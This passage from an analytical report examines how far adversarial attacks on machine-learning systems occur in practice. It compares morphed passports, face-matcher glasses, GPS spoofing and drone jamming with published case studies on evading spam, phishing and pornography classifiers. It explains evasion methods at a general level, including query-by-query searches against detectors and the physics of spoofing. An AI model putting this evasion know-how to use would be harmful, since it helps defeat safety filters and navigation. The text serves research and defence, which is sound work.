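Estimates of the total across Europe conflict. Science Norway reports that European border inspectors have discovered over 1,000 morphed passports. But according to Biometric Update, when a European research project surveyed 20 agencies from 19 countries, about half had never found one and the rest had found between one and five. Together, those agencies had found roughly 50 at most. The two figures may cover different agencies or years, and Europol says no exact numbers are available. The 40 Slovenian cases are therefore safer to rely on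 than the figure of 1,000.

People discovered most of the morphs in that survey by eye, so we can infer little about how many they missed. Europol reports that even trained experts rarely detect more than 60% of manipulated photographs. Germany responded with a law, described in Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*, that requires applicants to have their picture taken at the passport office or by a photographer who submits it digitally. This defence works however someone made the morph, even if they computed it to fool the border's own face-matching software.

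### Likeness and matcher error

Face swaps and morphs are made by computation, but they are not adversarial examples, because making them requires knowledge of faces but no access to a matcher and no search for its errors. Fraunhofer IGD's *Passport photos at passport offices only?* says that morphing precisely overlaps the points that identification algorithms compare, but any convincing blend must align the eyes, nose and mouth to avoid doubled features.

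Deepfakes are harder to classify as adversarial examples because the software is often trained to fool a model, but not the one the bank uses. Europol says developers often train a pair of networks, one that makes false pictures and one that tries to detect them, until the detector can no longer tell false pictures from real ones. The detector belongs to the developer and checks whether a picture looks real. It doesn't check whose face the picture shows, as the bank's matcher does.

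Some developers also use a public face-recognition network during training, so that the network gives a swapped face a vector close to the victim's. This closely resembles an attack through a surrogate model. It would count as a real attack even if the fraudster had only downloaded the program, just as it would if a burglar wore an adversarial shirt bought from a shop.

The better reason for excluding ordinary face swaps is that the matcher is correct that the picture shows the victim's face, and a person comparing it with the victim's passport would probably agree. The fraudster deceives the system about whether that face was in front of the camera. It would be different if a fraudster had altered a swapped video until a particular liveness detector accepted it, or if a forger had made 50 morphs and kept the one that scored best on a public matcher. No account of these cases describes either.

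If someone had searched for an adversarial image to fool a particular face matcher, that matcher would report a strong match on the seized picture, while people would see a different person and unrelated matchers would find no match. An error confined to one model would also be the sign of such a search on a painted truck.

### Glasses computed against a face matcher

The printed eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues presented in 2016 do exploit a matcher's errors. The researchers had full access to the face-recognition networks they attacked, and their program used the gradient to choose colours for the frames, leaving the rest of the face unchanged. Like the program behind the stop-sign stickers, it worked from several photographs and allowed for the printer's limits. It also avoided abrupt changes of colour.

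A male researcher wearing one pair of the glasses was recognised as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of photographs. With another wearer and target, the same network gave the target's name only about 16% of the time. Nobody would have mistaken the first man for Jovovich, so the error was specific to the network. But the networks only chose a name from a fixed list, while a bank has to decide whether a selfie matches one particular document.

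In 2021 the Chinese security company RealAI reported another demonstration, this one on finished products. Its researchers computed patterns from a photograph of a phone's owner, printed them and attached them to glasses. They said a person wearing the glasses had unlocked 19 Android phones, while an iPhone in the same test stayed locked.

Glasses with an adversarial pattern could help a fraudster pass a bank's liveness check, because the wearer can blink and turn their head on request. The fraudster wouldn't need to animate a photograph or hijack a camera. However, the glasses would have to fool the bank's own face matcher as the head turns, and the bank could ask the applicant to take them off.

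None of the prosecutions described here involves such glasses or any other adversarial perturbation. However, most of these accounts are short press or police summaries, and a full judgment could give more technical detail.

Europol's cybercrime assessment for 2025 contains a hint of criminal use. According to Biometric Update's summary, criminals can use adversarial learning to create "fake digital fingerprints" that get past security checks. The passage names no case, and in cybercrime a digital fingerprint can also mean the identifying details of a browser or device.

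Europol's report on biometrics describes a similar method for real fingerprints. An attacker uses a particular system for detecting fakes to compute noise, adds the noise to a fingerprint image and prints the result. The evidence for this method comes from research papers, and Europol cautions that most of the weaknesses academics report are still at the laboratory testing stage.

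## GPS spoofing and drone jamming as documented attacks

Attacks on satellite navigation have occurred outside the laboratory for years. Armies now routinely jam or fake the signals, airlines record the effects, and ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, has formally condemned two states for it. These are officially confirmed, hostile attacks on equipment in service, but they are not adversarial examples, because they act on a radio signal and don't exploit the errors of a learned model.

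### How a receiver finds its position

GPS is the American satellite-navigation system. Russia, China and Europe run similar ones, and the general term for all of them is global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time the signal left. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, about 300 m per microsecond, to get its distance from the satellite. A signal from a satellite 20,200 km overhead takes about 67 milliseconds to arrive.

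The clock in an ordinary receiver is not accurate enough for this. An error of one microsecond would put every distance out by 300 m. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as another unknown and solves one equation for each satellite:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error.

The three coordinates of the position and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

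A jammer broadcasts noise on the satellites' frequency until the receiver can't pick out their signals and stops giving a position. A spoofer broadcasts imitation signals with altered timing. Suppose one satellite is low in the east, another is low in the west and a third is directly overhead. To move the computed position 300 m east, the attacker makes the eastern signal arrive a microsecond early and the western one a microsecond late, and leaves the timing of the overhead signal unchanged. The receiver still calculates correctly, but it uses false arrival times and so reports the wrong position.

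The false signals all travel from the attacker's transmitter, so the distance to a given receiver delays them all equally. An equal delay changes only the receiver's computed clock error, not its computed position. Every receiver that accepts the false signals therefore computes the same false position, wherever it actually is, so ships scattered across a bay can all appear at one airport.

Crews usually notice jamming at once because their equipment stops receiving satellite signals. Spoofing is harder to notice and sometimes triggers no cockpit warning. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, rates spoofing the greater safety risk for that reason.

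### How little power an attacker needs

A GPS signal reaches the ground at about −128.5 dBm, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. This is weaker than the receiver's own background noise, so the receiver can detect the signal only by matching it against a known code.

Now put a 1-watt transmitter 10 km away in clear view. One watt is 30 dBm. At the main civilian GPS frequency, 1,575 MHz, the signal loses

32.44 + 20 log₁₀(10) + 20 log₁₀(1,575) ≈ 116.4 decibels

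on the way and arrives at about −86.4 dBm. That is 42.1 decibels above the satellite's signal, or some 16,000 times stronger, which is enough to defeat many ordinary receivers.

A spoofer needs far less power than a jammer, because its signal carries the code that the receiver is searching for. Received power falls with the square of the distance. At 350 km, roughly the limit of the line of sight between a ground transmitter and an airliner at cruising height, a one-watt signal would still arrive about 13 times stronger than the satellites' signals. That is probably too weak to jam the airliner's receiver but could be strong enough to spoof it. In practice, hills, buildings and the aircraft's own body would all weaken the signal.

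A GPS spoofer needs no knowledge of the target's software, because civilian GPS signals follow a published specification that every receiver must also follow. One transmitter affects every receiver in range. Computing a pattern that fools a camera-based system is much harder. Wang and colleagues' stickers mostly failed on production cars, and even a sticker that works affects only the sign it is stuck to.

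A GPS spoofer computes its signal from the GPS signal specification and the false position, not by searching for inputs that a model gets wrong.

### Interference with airliners

The best measure of scale comes from data that aircraft record automatically. IATA's programme covers more than 300 operators, and its risk assessment gives the number of GPS losses per 1,000 flights:

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
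|---|---|
| 2021 (from August) | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

In total, the programme recorded about 1.5 million signal losses in 30.7 million flights. One flight can lose the signal several times, so the share of flights affected may be lower than the nearly 5% these totals suggest. The rate almost levelled off in 2025, though late reports may still raise that year's figure. The programme did not yet have a measure for spoofing, and a spoofed receiver may keep reporting a position with no sign of a fault.

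Airline reports show a steeper rise. According to IATA (2026), reported jamming was 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reported spoofing was 193% higher. Recorded losses rose by only 43% over the same period, so some of the increase in jamming reports may come from crews reporting a larger share of incidents.

Counts of reports also depend heavily on who collects them. India's aviation ministry told parliament of 1,951 cases between November 2023 and November 2025, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. But at a meeting of regional specialists in May 2025, ICAO's Asia-Pacific office said it had received no incident reports since the previous year, according to ICAO's *Global Updates on GNSS RFI Matters and Proposal for Discussion* (2026). In Europe, the safety agency EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach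 to an airport. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which takes the figure from the trade magazine Aviation Week, adds an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher. The foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, doesn't show how the estimate was reached.

EASA (2026) also infers interference from what aircraft broadcast. Each aircraft regularly sends out its position with a quality score from 0 to 11. A score of 11 means the position is accurate to within 7.5 m, and 0 means it could be more than 20 nautical miles out. EASA looks for regions where the scores of several aircraft that had been sending good positions drop below 7. It treats an impossible speed, such as a broadcast position moving 50 km in ten seconds, as a sign of spoofing.

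In the 30 days to 25 November 2026, this method flagged 49 of the world's air traffic control regions. Ankara was first on the list, which included regions as far apart as northern Norway, Mogadishu and Khabarovsk. EASA marked ten of the regions as affected by spoofing.

For most flights the result is extra work and delay. Pilots get false warnings to pull up. Some climb without first telling controllers, and others ask controllers to steer them by radar. The airline pilots' federation IFALPA (2026) mentions diversions and temporary airspace closures. IATA found that a receiver often took more than 30 minutes to recover after exposure, so the fault can last well beyond the transmitter's range.

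### Which states are responsible

Six countries around the Baltic traced interference to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov in Russia. In their joint report to ICAO, described in GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, they counted nearly 123,000 affected flights, operated by 365 airlines, between January and April 2025. In April, more than 27% of flights in the region experienced interference.

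According to Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency, Latvia then presented the evidence to ICAO's governing council in a closed session in June 2025. The council told Russia to stop within 30 days and to say what it had done. The agency says Russia did not reply and monitoring continued to find interference, so the council took the matter to the full assembly of member states.

On 3 October 2025 the ICAO assembly endorsed its council's finding that interference from North Korea and from Russian territory broke the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty governing international civil aviation. The North Korean interference had affected the airspace around Incheon, South Korea, since 2 October 2024, according to a council decision reposted by ALA. No state has received a comparable finding for an attack on a perception model.

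The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025) reports that the assembly overwhelmingly backed the resolution against Russia. According to Latvia, the council had examined technical evidence before it acted. ICAO can't force Russia to comply, so the finding establishes responsibility but doesn't stop the interference. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that the interference will continue for the foreseeable future and aims to contain the threat for at least three years.

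IATA names armed forces as the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. The interference is hostile, but airliners are often not the intended targets. An army that wants to protect a port from satellite-guided drones has to interfere with satellite signals across the sky above it, which also affects passing airliners.

### Interference with ships

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel brought the same problem to the Persian Gulf. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which issues warnings to merchant ships, reported more than 600 disruptions within 24 hours in its 11 March note. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reports that roughly 1,100 ships were affected. Tracking maps showed some of them at airports, inland in Iran or on top of a nuclear power plant.

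By 3 May, JMIC described the interference as sporadic and below its March level. It was heavy again in November, affecting up to 1,000 ships a day near the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026). Shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

A specialist quoted by Lloyd's List thought the interference came from both Iran, which was trying to deny others the use of the strait, and neighbouring countries, which had switched on their defences against drones. "The entire region is full of noise from lots of sources," he said. Lloyd's List also describes a criminal use, in which a ship hides its location while it illegally transfers cargo to another ship. A crew can also do this by falsifying the position their ship broadcasts, without deceiving any GPS receiver, so a strange track on a map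 isn't proof of GPS spoofing.

The UN's agencies for shipping (IMO), aviation (ICAO) and telecommunications (ITU) have jointly called for the protection of satellite navigation from harmful interference.

### A crash in New Mexico and a grounding in the Red Sea

On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance, a Beech King Air, hit a mountain near Ruidoso, New Mexico, before dawn, killing all four people aboard. About five weeks later the National Transportation Safety Board confirmed in a preliminary report that the US military had been jamming GPS in the area. Funk (2026) reports in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* that the jamming made the aircraft's GPS malfunction and that the authorities had warned pilots to expect jamming.

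Controllers had asked the military to stop jamming. At 12:10 a.m. they told the military that the aircraft was approaching by sight and that jamming could resume, according to *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from AOPA, an American association of private pilots.

The jamming is established, but how much it contributed to the crash is not. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says only that it "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation. The jamming was also a planned military activity with no hostile purpose. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) gives a possible reason for it. Todd Humphreys, who heads the laboratory and has taken part in GPS tests at the nearby White Sands Missile Range, says that some tests there involve spoofing. The army placed powerful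 jammers along the edge of the range to keep the false signals from misleading civilian aircraft, because losing the signal was supposed to be safer than following a false one.

Investigators could confirm the jamming quickly because the military had announced it in advance. No one had announced the suspected interference in the Red Sea, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground on 10 May 2025. The day before, a British naval information service had passed on several reports of GPS interference in the area. The tracking company Pole Star Global found positions that the ship couldn't have occupied and, in images published by gCaptain, attributed them to interference. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that several independent analyses point to deliberate interference but that MSC has not confirmed it.

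The false track is strong evidence of interference near the ship, but it doesn't show that the crew steered by the false position. According to the analysis company Windward, positions in the region were jumping by an average of 6,300 km in early 2025, and no ship's officer would believe a jump of that size. An error of a few hundred metres would be much more dangerous and much harder to find on a map afterwards.

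### Jamming drones in Ukraine

A pilot who flies a drone by video depends on two radio links, one that carries commands to the drone and one that carries the picture back. An enemy can jam either link, as well as satellite navigation signals, which matter most to drones that fly long distances.

A jammer beside the target has an advantage over the pilot because it is closer to the attacking drone. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone, the jammer is 1 km from it, and both transmit 1 watt on the same frequency, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger than the pilot's when it reaches the drone. When the drone is 100 m from the target, the ratio is about 10,000. Hills and trees add to this advantage, since a drone that descends to attack often loses its line of sight to the pilot's antenna. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last seconds of the flight.

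RUSI has published the most widely quoted estimates of drone losses. Its study of the first five months of the full-scale invasion found that Ukraine had lost about 90% of its drones, and that an ordinary quadcopter survived around three flights. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and described Russian electronic warfare aimed mainly at drones. By early 2025, they estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilot and the part of the front.

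None of these figures covers jamming alone. Soldiers also shoot drones down, batteries and motors fail, pilots make mistakes, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes bring down Ukrainian drones. But jamming was clearly a major cause, because both armies changed their drones to escape it.

The simplest way to avoid jamming was to control drones by cable. From 2024 Russia, and then Ukraine, used growing numbers of drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, commonly 10 to 20 km long. Commands and video travel through the fibre, so radio jammers don't affect them. But the spool is heavy, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, so these drones can't reach targets such as supply trucks 200 km behind the front.

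The other way to get around jamming was to put software like the Hornet's on the drone, so that it could follow a chosen target by camera through the last stretch of its flight, where jamming is strongest. Some longer-range drones also navigate without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored images.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Such estimates rely largely on what developers and soldiers say, and results vary with weather and terrain. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs an average of about 6.7 drones per hit without the software (1 ÷ 0.15) and about 1.3 with it (1 ÷ 0.75).

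Jamming affects the prospects for adversarial examples in two opposite ways. While drones depended on radio, a Russian unit that wanted to stop them had little reason to study their vision software. A jammer was the better choice for a defender with limited time and money because it worked against every drone on the same frequency, and the operator didn't need to know who had built it.

Jamming is no longer worthwhile once drones fly the last stretch by camera. If a pattern on a truck could then undo the whole gain from the camera software, the attacker would need about five more drones for each hit. The same pattern would have been much less useful in 2022, when a person steered the drone all the way. The stripes on Russian trucks look like an early response to this change, although, as far as anyone has shown, the painters chose them by eye.

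Civil aviation has not turned to cameras as a backup for GPS. EASA and EUROCONTROL want airlines to fall back on ground radio beacons and onboard motion sensors, and want enough of the old beacons kept working to allow this. Spoofing an airliner's GPS therefore creates no new reason to attack a camera. The incentive is growing mainly in weapons, where adversarial patterns are hard for outsiders to examine and armies keep their results secret.

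### From university demonstration to mass use

In 2003 an ICAO conference discussed spoofing but offered no specific defences against it. The experts thought spoofing was difficult to carry out and expected normal procedures to detect it. According to ICAO's 2026 paper, spoofing was indeed difficult at the time.

In 2008, Humphreys, then at Cornell University, and his colleagues described a portable spoofer they had built for civilian GPS. In June 2012, at White Sands, his team from Austin sent false signals to a small hovering helicopter drone. The signals made the drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot flew it down towards the ground until a safety pilot took over. In the summer of 2013, his team went aboard a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission, and gradually shifted its computed position to one side. The crew corrected what looked like a small drift,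 which turned the yacht off course, but the chart display showed it going straight and no alarm sounded.

ICAO's 2012 conference mentioned spoofers in its recommendations. Spoofing tools became cheaper over the next few years. By 2015, anyone could download free software that generated false GPS signals and transmit them with a programmable radio that cost a few hundred dollars.

The first well-known mass incident came in June 2017, when at least 20 ships in the Black Sea received GPS positions that placed them at an airport. In September 2023, flight crews near Iraq and Iran began reporting false signals that disabled their navigation. OPSGROUP, a network of pilots and other flight staff, estimated that spoofing affected around 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. ICAO's air navigation conference in 2024 expressed concern about the escalation.

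The spoofing of ships in the Black Sea came five years after the drone test at White Sands, and routine spoofing of airliners came about eleven years after the test. Computed attacks on cameras also began with research demonstrations. Kurakin and colleagues photographed their printed images in 2016, and Eykholt's team put its stickers on stop signs in 2017, but nobody has publicly confirmed a hostile use in the nine years since. If these attacks had followed the timetable of GPS spoofing, the first mass incident would have happened a little before now, and routine use would not be expected yet.

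The comparison is a reason to avoid complacency. Specialists in 2003 had good reasons to call spoofing impractical, but those reasons no longer held once equipment became cheaper. Computed patterns are already further along in one respect, since Weckert needed only published code and a printer to make his shirt.

It is much weaker as a forecast. Armies had jammed radio signals for decades before 2012, and they already had the transmitters, trained operators and budgets. Some may have been able to spoof GPS before any university showed it publicly. In December 2011, six months before the test at White Sands, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer said that Iran had spoofed its GPS. Nobody has confirmed his account, but it is hard to argue in light of it that universities invented the attack and states simply copied it.

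GPS receivers and vision models also differ in how long they stay vulnerable. GPS receivers share one published signal, and aircraft keep the same equipment for many years. EASA and EUROCONTROL accept that they can't fit technical remedies to every aircraft type in the short term, so a spoofer that works this year will probably work next year. Vision models differ between makers, their designs are often secret, and an update can weaken an adversarial pattern that took weeks to compute.

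Motive may matter more than any of this. Spoofing spread when cheap drones and missiles gave armies a reason to disrupt satellite navigation across whole regions every day. Cameras on drones are beginning to provide a similar reason to attack machine vision. Whether anyone uses patterns computed to fool a vision model depends partly on how well paint, smoke and netting work, since an army can buy those without hiring anyone to study the model.

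## The argument that real attackers do not compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers of every kind, not only armies, prefer simple tricks to studying a model. The title of their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, has become a catchphrase in later papers. The idea came out of a seminar in Germany in July 2022 where, according to their slides, people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

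The argument has four steps:

1. Attackers want a result, usually money, and choose the cheapest way to get it.
2. A model in service is one part of a larger system, and outsiders usually can't see how that system works.
3. Simple tricks often get past such systems.
4. Attackers therefore have little reason to compute adversarial examples, and rarely do.

Someone who could carry out a computed attack would usually find something easier to do, even if the attack would work. For example, a person who wants cars to drive through a junction without stopping can take down the stop sign. Removing it works on every make of car and on human drivers too.

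The economic argument is older than the catchphrase. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues examined the scenarios that researchers used to justify work on adversarial examples and concluded that many were unrealistic or contrived, according to Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the American think tank RAND. Gilmer's group wrote mainly about computer vision. Apruzzese and colleagues took their evidence from deployed systems, but it concerned spam, phishing and malware, none of which involves a camera. Yet the research they criticise is mostly about images. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences they reviewed from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% used images in their tests, compared with 5% that used malware, phishing or network intrusion.

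Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in a Twitter discussion reprinted by Apruzzese and colleagues that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature for a defender to recognise, not optimising an adversarial example. He bet that if somebody used the published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours. Battista Biggio, whose group had computed some of the first adversarial examples in 2013, tended to agree about a company's priorities, but he thought that an automated search could still find blind spots in a complex system.

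Berlin's reasoning depends on the scale of the attack. A malware seller has to infect thousands of computers, so a defence that appears after a few hours ruins the business. But someone who needs to get one truck past one drone can finish before anyone updates the defences.

### Facebook's layers of defence

The first case study describes how Facebook stops spam. One of the paper's authors works for Meta, Facebook's owner, so the account is first-hand, though it is also the company's own description of its defences. A spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link has to get past four layers:

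1. Automation. Is a script or bot doing this?
2. Access. Did the poster obtain the account honestly, or is it fake or stolen?
3. Activity. Does the account behave like an ordinary user's, or does it post too much and too fast?
4. Application. Does the content itself break the rules?

The image classifiers that researchers usually attack belong mainly to the last layer, so a spammer gains little by defeating them. For example, if a post had an even chance of passing each layer, independently of the others, it would get through all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). An adversarial image that always passed the last layer would raise this to 12.5%. A convincing account that always passed the first three layers would raise it to 50%, even with an ordinary picture.

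The layers also make it hard to search for a picture that works. A blocked spammer doesn't know which layer caught the post. Facebook may ban the account, remove the picture, show a puzzle or wait, and it may not respond to the same post the same way each time. Anyone who tries thousands of pictures in a short time looks like a bot and fails at the first layer.

This is good evidence of how difficult the target is, but the case study includes no count of the attacks that got through and no account of how they succeeded. It also applies poorly to surveillance cameras, which film anyone who walks past, whether or not they have an account. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that a spammer who posts rarely and imitates ordinary users is hard to detect, but they expect few such spammers because a single spam post earns very little. Evading a weapon even once could save a crew and its vehicle, which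 would justify far more effort.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

For the second case study, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples made by criminals. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" produced six, but they found no evidence in these results of a real incident caused by an adversarial example. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector.

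A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or other company to steal passwords. The detector runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of the page to look for logos, compare the page with genuine ones and find password boxes. It then gives a confidence score and sends pages with uncertain scores to human analysts.

In July 2022 the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages. Apruzzese and colleagues considered only imitations of the 40 most targeted websites, which left 9,174 pages the detector was uncertain about. Two of them looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped after 4,600, when they had 100 candidates. The rest were just unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

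The 100 candidates contained tricks that phishers have used for decades:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

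The counts add up to more than 100 because some pages used several tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the phishers were unlikely to have computed gradients, since blurring a logo takes less effort and works.

The sample has a serious gap, however, because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. If a phisher had computed a page that fooled the detector completely, the detector would have passed it with confidence and no analyst would have seen it. Analysts would also have missed a crude trick that worked perfectly, so the gap doesn't show that computed pages were common.

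Nobody can reliably recognise a computed page on sight. If the two authors could, finding none among 100 candidates would suggest, with 95% confidence, that such pages made up less than about 3% of similar candidates (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Apruzzese and colleagues say that they can't be certain about any of the pages, and that only the attacker could settle the matter. Their closing remark that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients—but we cannot prove it yet!" is much more cautious than the paper's title.

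### A contest with seven detectors

The third case study is a 42-day contest held in August and September 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change the code so that each page looked the same to a visitor but got past seven detectors. They could submit any page and see the probability of phishing that each detector assigned to it. A probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Among contestants with equal scores, the one with the fewest queries won.

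Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners averaged fewer than five queries for each of the 70 combinations of page and detector, while the fourth team averaged about 143. The winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who knew a great deal about web pages. The fourth team had apparently automated its search.

Researchers often measure the resources an attack needs by counting queries. The winners' attack used the fewest, but Apruzzese and colleagues point out that this count leaves out human labour. The contestant in third place worked alone and finished on day 12, while the two winners didn't finish until day 42. Elapsed days aren't working days, though, and the winners had waited to see how others scored. The fourth team's automated search probably needed little human effort.

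That last result counts against the catchphrase, because a criminal with no reason to limit queries might well prefer 10,000 automated attempts to several days of expert work. The contest's rules also discouraged computation by penalising queries. The winners said they had first considered copying the detectors with a model of their own, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw how few the leader had used. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that the timing was quite as the winners described, but they agree that without a public leaderboard the winners might have copied the detectors.

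A malware contest in 2020 supports the argument better. Contestants had to get 50 malicious programs past a set of detectors, including one whose designers expected attackers to probe it with queries. That detector stopped 77% of the malware submitted. The winning attackers knew about more complex methods but didn't need them. They got all 50 programs past every detector, mostly by hiding each one inside another program.

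### Distorted pictures on Chinese social media

The largest study of criminals trying to fool image classifiers, *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019), predates the catchphrase. It examined pornographic pictures that advertised illicit apps, websites and other products on two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. Both platforms ban such pictures, so the advertisers distorted them to get past automatic checks. People could plainly see the distortion, but the pictures only had to remain attractive to them.

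Yuan and colleagues collected about four million images in 2018 and built a tool to find the distorted advertisements. The tool first kept pictures that contained text or a QR code, since advertisers have to tell people where to go. It then located each person in the picture and checked that region for explicit content, which reduced the effect of distortion elsewhere. Finally, it ran the picture through four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept it if at least one missed the explicit content. In a test on 500 labelled pictures, 91% of those the tool flagged were distorted advertisements, and it found 85% of the distorted advertisements in the set.

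The tool flagged 4,353 pictures. Noise was the most common distortion, in 48.9% of them. Advertisers covered part of the picture in 34.8%, rotated it in 24.9% and blurred it in 19.0%. Many pictures combined several methods. All four detectors missed 35.6% of the pictures, and even the best detector, Yahoo's, caught only 39.7%. These figures make the detectors look worse than they were, because the tool discarded any picture that all four had caught.

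Yuan and colleagues also distorted 250 ordinary pornographic pictures themselves and tested them on the Google and Yahoo detectors. A little noise made the pictures harder for both to detect, and adding more had little further effect. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees helped it evade detection much more than rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees. Among the recoloured pictures, green ones were the hardest to detect, probably because the detectors relied on skin colour. An advertiser could discover any of these effects in an afternoon with a photo editor.

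The researchers then searched the advertisements for computed adversarial examples by looking for pictures with almost invisible changes that got past all four detectors. They found none. To check that their tool could find such pictures, they computed 200 of their own against Yahoo's detector. All 200 fooled it, and the tool flagged 196.

This is the best evidence for the argument, partly because the advertisers could have computed gradients. Yahoo had published its model in 2017, so anyone could have used its gradients to alter a picture and hoped that the picture would also get past the platforms' own checks. The advertisers seem to have used a photo editor instead. But the search covered only nearly invisible changes. An advertiser could also have computed visible noise, and the picture would have been counted among the 2,130 with noise. A person may not be able to tell computed noise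 from random noise.

In a smaller check of about 80,000 images on Twitter, Yuan and colleagues found only six such pictures, and they attribute the difference to stricter censorship in China. Attackers distort pictures where a platform would otherwise delete them, just as Russian crews painted trucks when drones began targeting them.

### Searching without gradients

Even if real attackers do not compute gradients, they could still use adversarial examples, because an attacker can search for a harmful input without a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point about its own gradient-based attack. A criminal could follow the same procedure but choose changes at random, test each one and keep the best.

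An attacker who knows the weights of the 10,000-pixel toy detector described earlier can use the gradient to bring its score from 1.0 to below zero in one calculation. An attacker who sees only the score can brighten one pixel by 0.02, check whether the score rises or falls, and darken the pixel instead if it rises. Each query shows which way to change one pixel, and that change lowers the score by 0.0002, so the attacker needs just over 5,000 queries. Methods that change many pixels at once need far fewer.

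If the detector gives only a yes or no, an attacker learns nothing from changing one pixel unless the score is already close to the threshold, so the attacker has to begin with larger changes. The phishing contest was easier than a real attack on a closed system because contestants could see exact probabilities.

Real criminals get some feedback. A phisher can put up twenty versions of a page and see which stays off the blocklists longest. If the phisher then copies that version and varies it again, this is a crude search against the detector, and it would pass the test of optimisation even though each version contains nothing more advanced than a blurred logo. In the biggest advertising campaign that Yuan and colleagues found, 1,238 of 1,325 pictures were variants of a single image. The study doesn't establish whether the advertisers kept the variants that the platform failed to delete or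 just applied every filter they had.

There is fairly good evidence that criminals seldom use gradients. The evidence that they seldom search by trial and error is much weaker, because a finished picture doesn't show how many earlier versions its maker threw away.

### How well secrecy protects a model

The second step of the argument, that outsiders can't see the model, is sound for Facebook, which runs its classifiers on its own computers. But a camera or a drone can have its model stored on the device. Swearingen extracted a model from commercial surveillance cameras, and an army can recover the other side's drones from the battlefield.

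*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) describes a similar weakness in the antivirus program Cylance. Customers install the program on their own computers, so they have time to take it apart. People who did so found a list that the program used to avoid false alarms. When they copied text from the list into malicious files, Cylance classified the files as harmless. They reported the flaw to the company, so this was a demonstration rather than a real attack, but it shows that a company can't keep a model secret once people can buy it.

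In RAND's study, Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker loses by not knowing the model. They trained a small network to sort tiny photographs into ten classes with 73% accuracy, then attacked it with the one-step method from Goodfellow and colleagues. An attacker who knew everything about the network reduced its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had different training data, guessed the design wrong, and worked only with a surrogate network still reduced it to 18%.

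Secrecy gave the network little protection in that test, since the network would have been useless at either level. But the attacker could change every pixel of the image file directly, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case. Raff's group cites another evaluation in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. The difference can be even larger on finished products, as Wang and colleagues found when they tried their stickers on production cars.

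Keeping a model secret therefore seems to protect it best when the attacker must also work through a camera, at a distance, and cannot practise on the product. An attacker who buys or captures the product removes most of that protection.

### Simple tricks in military tests

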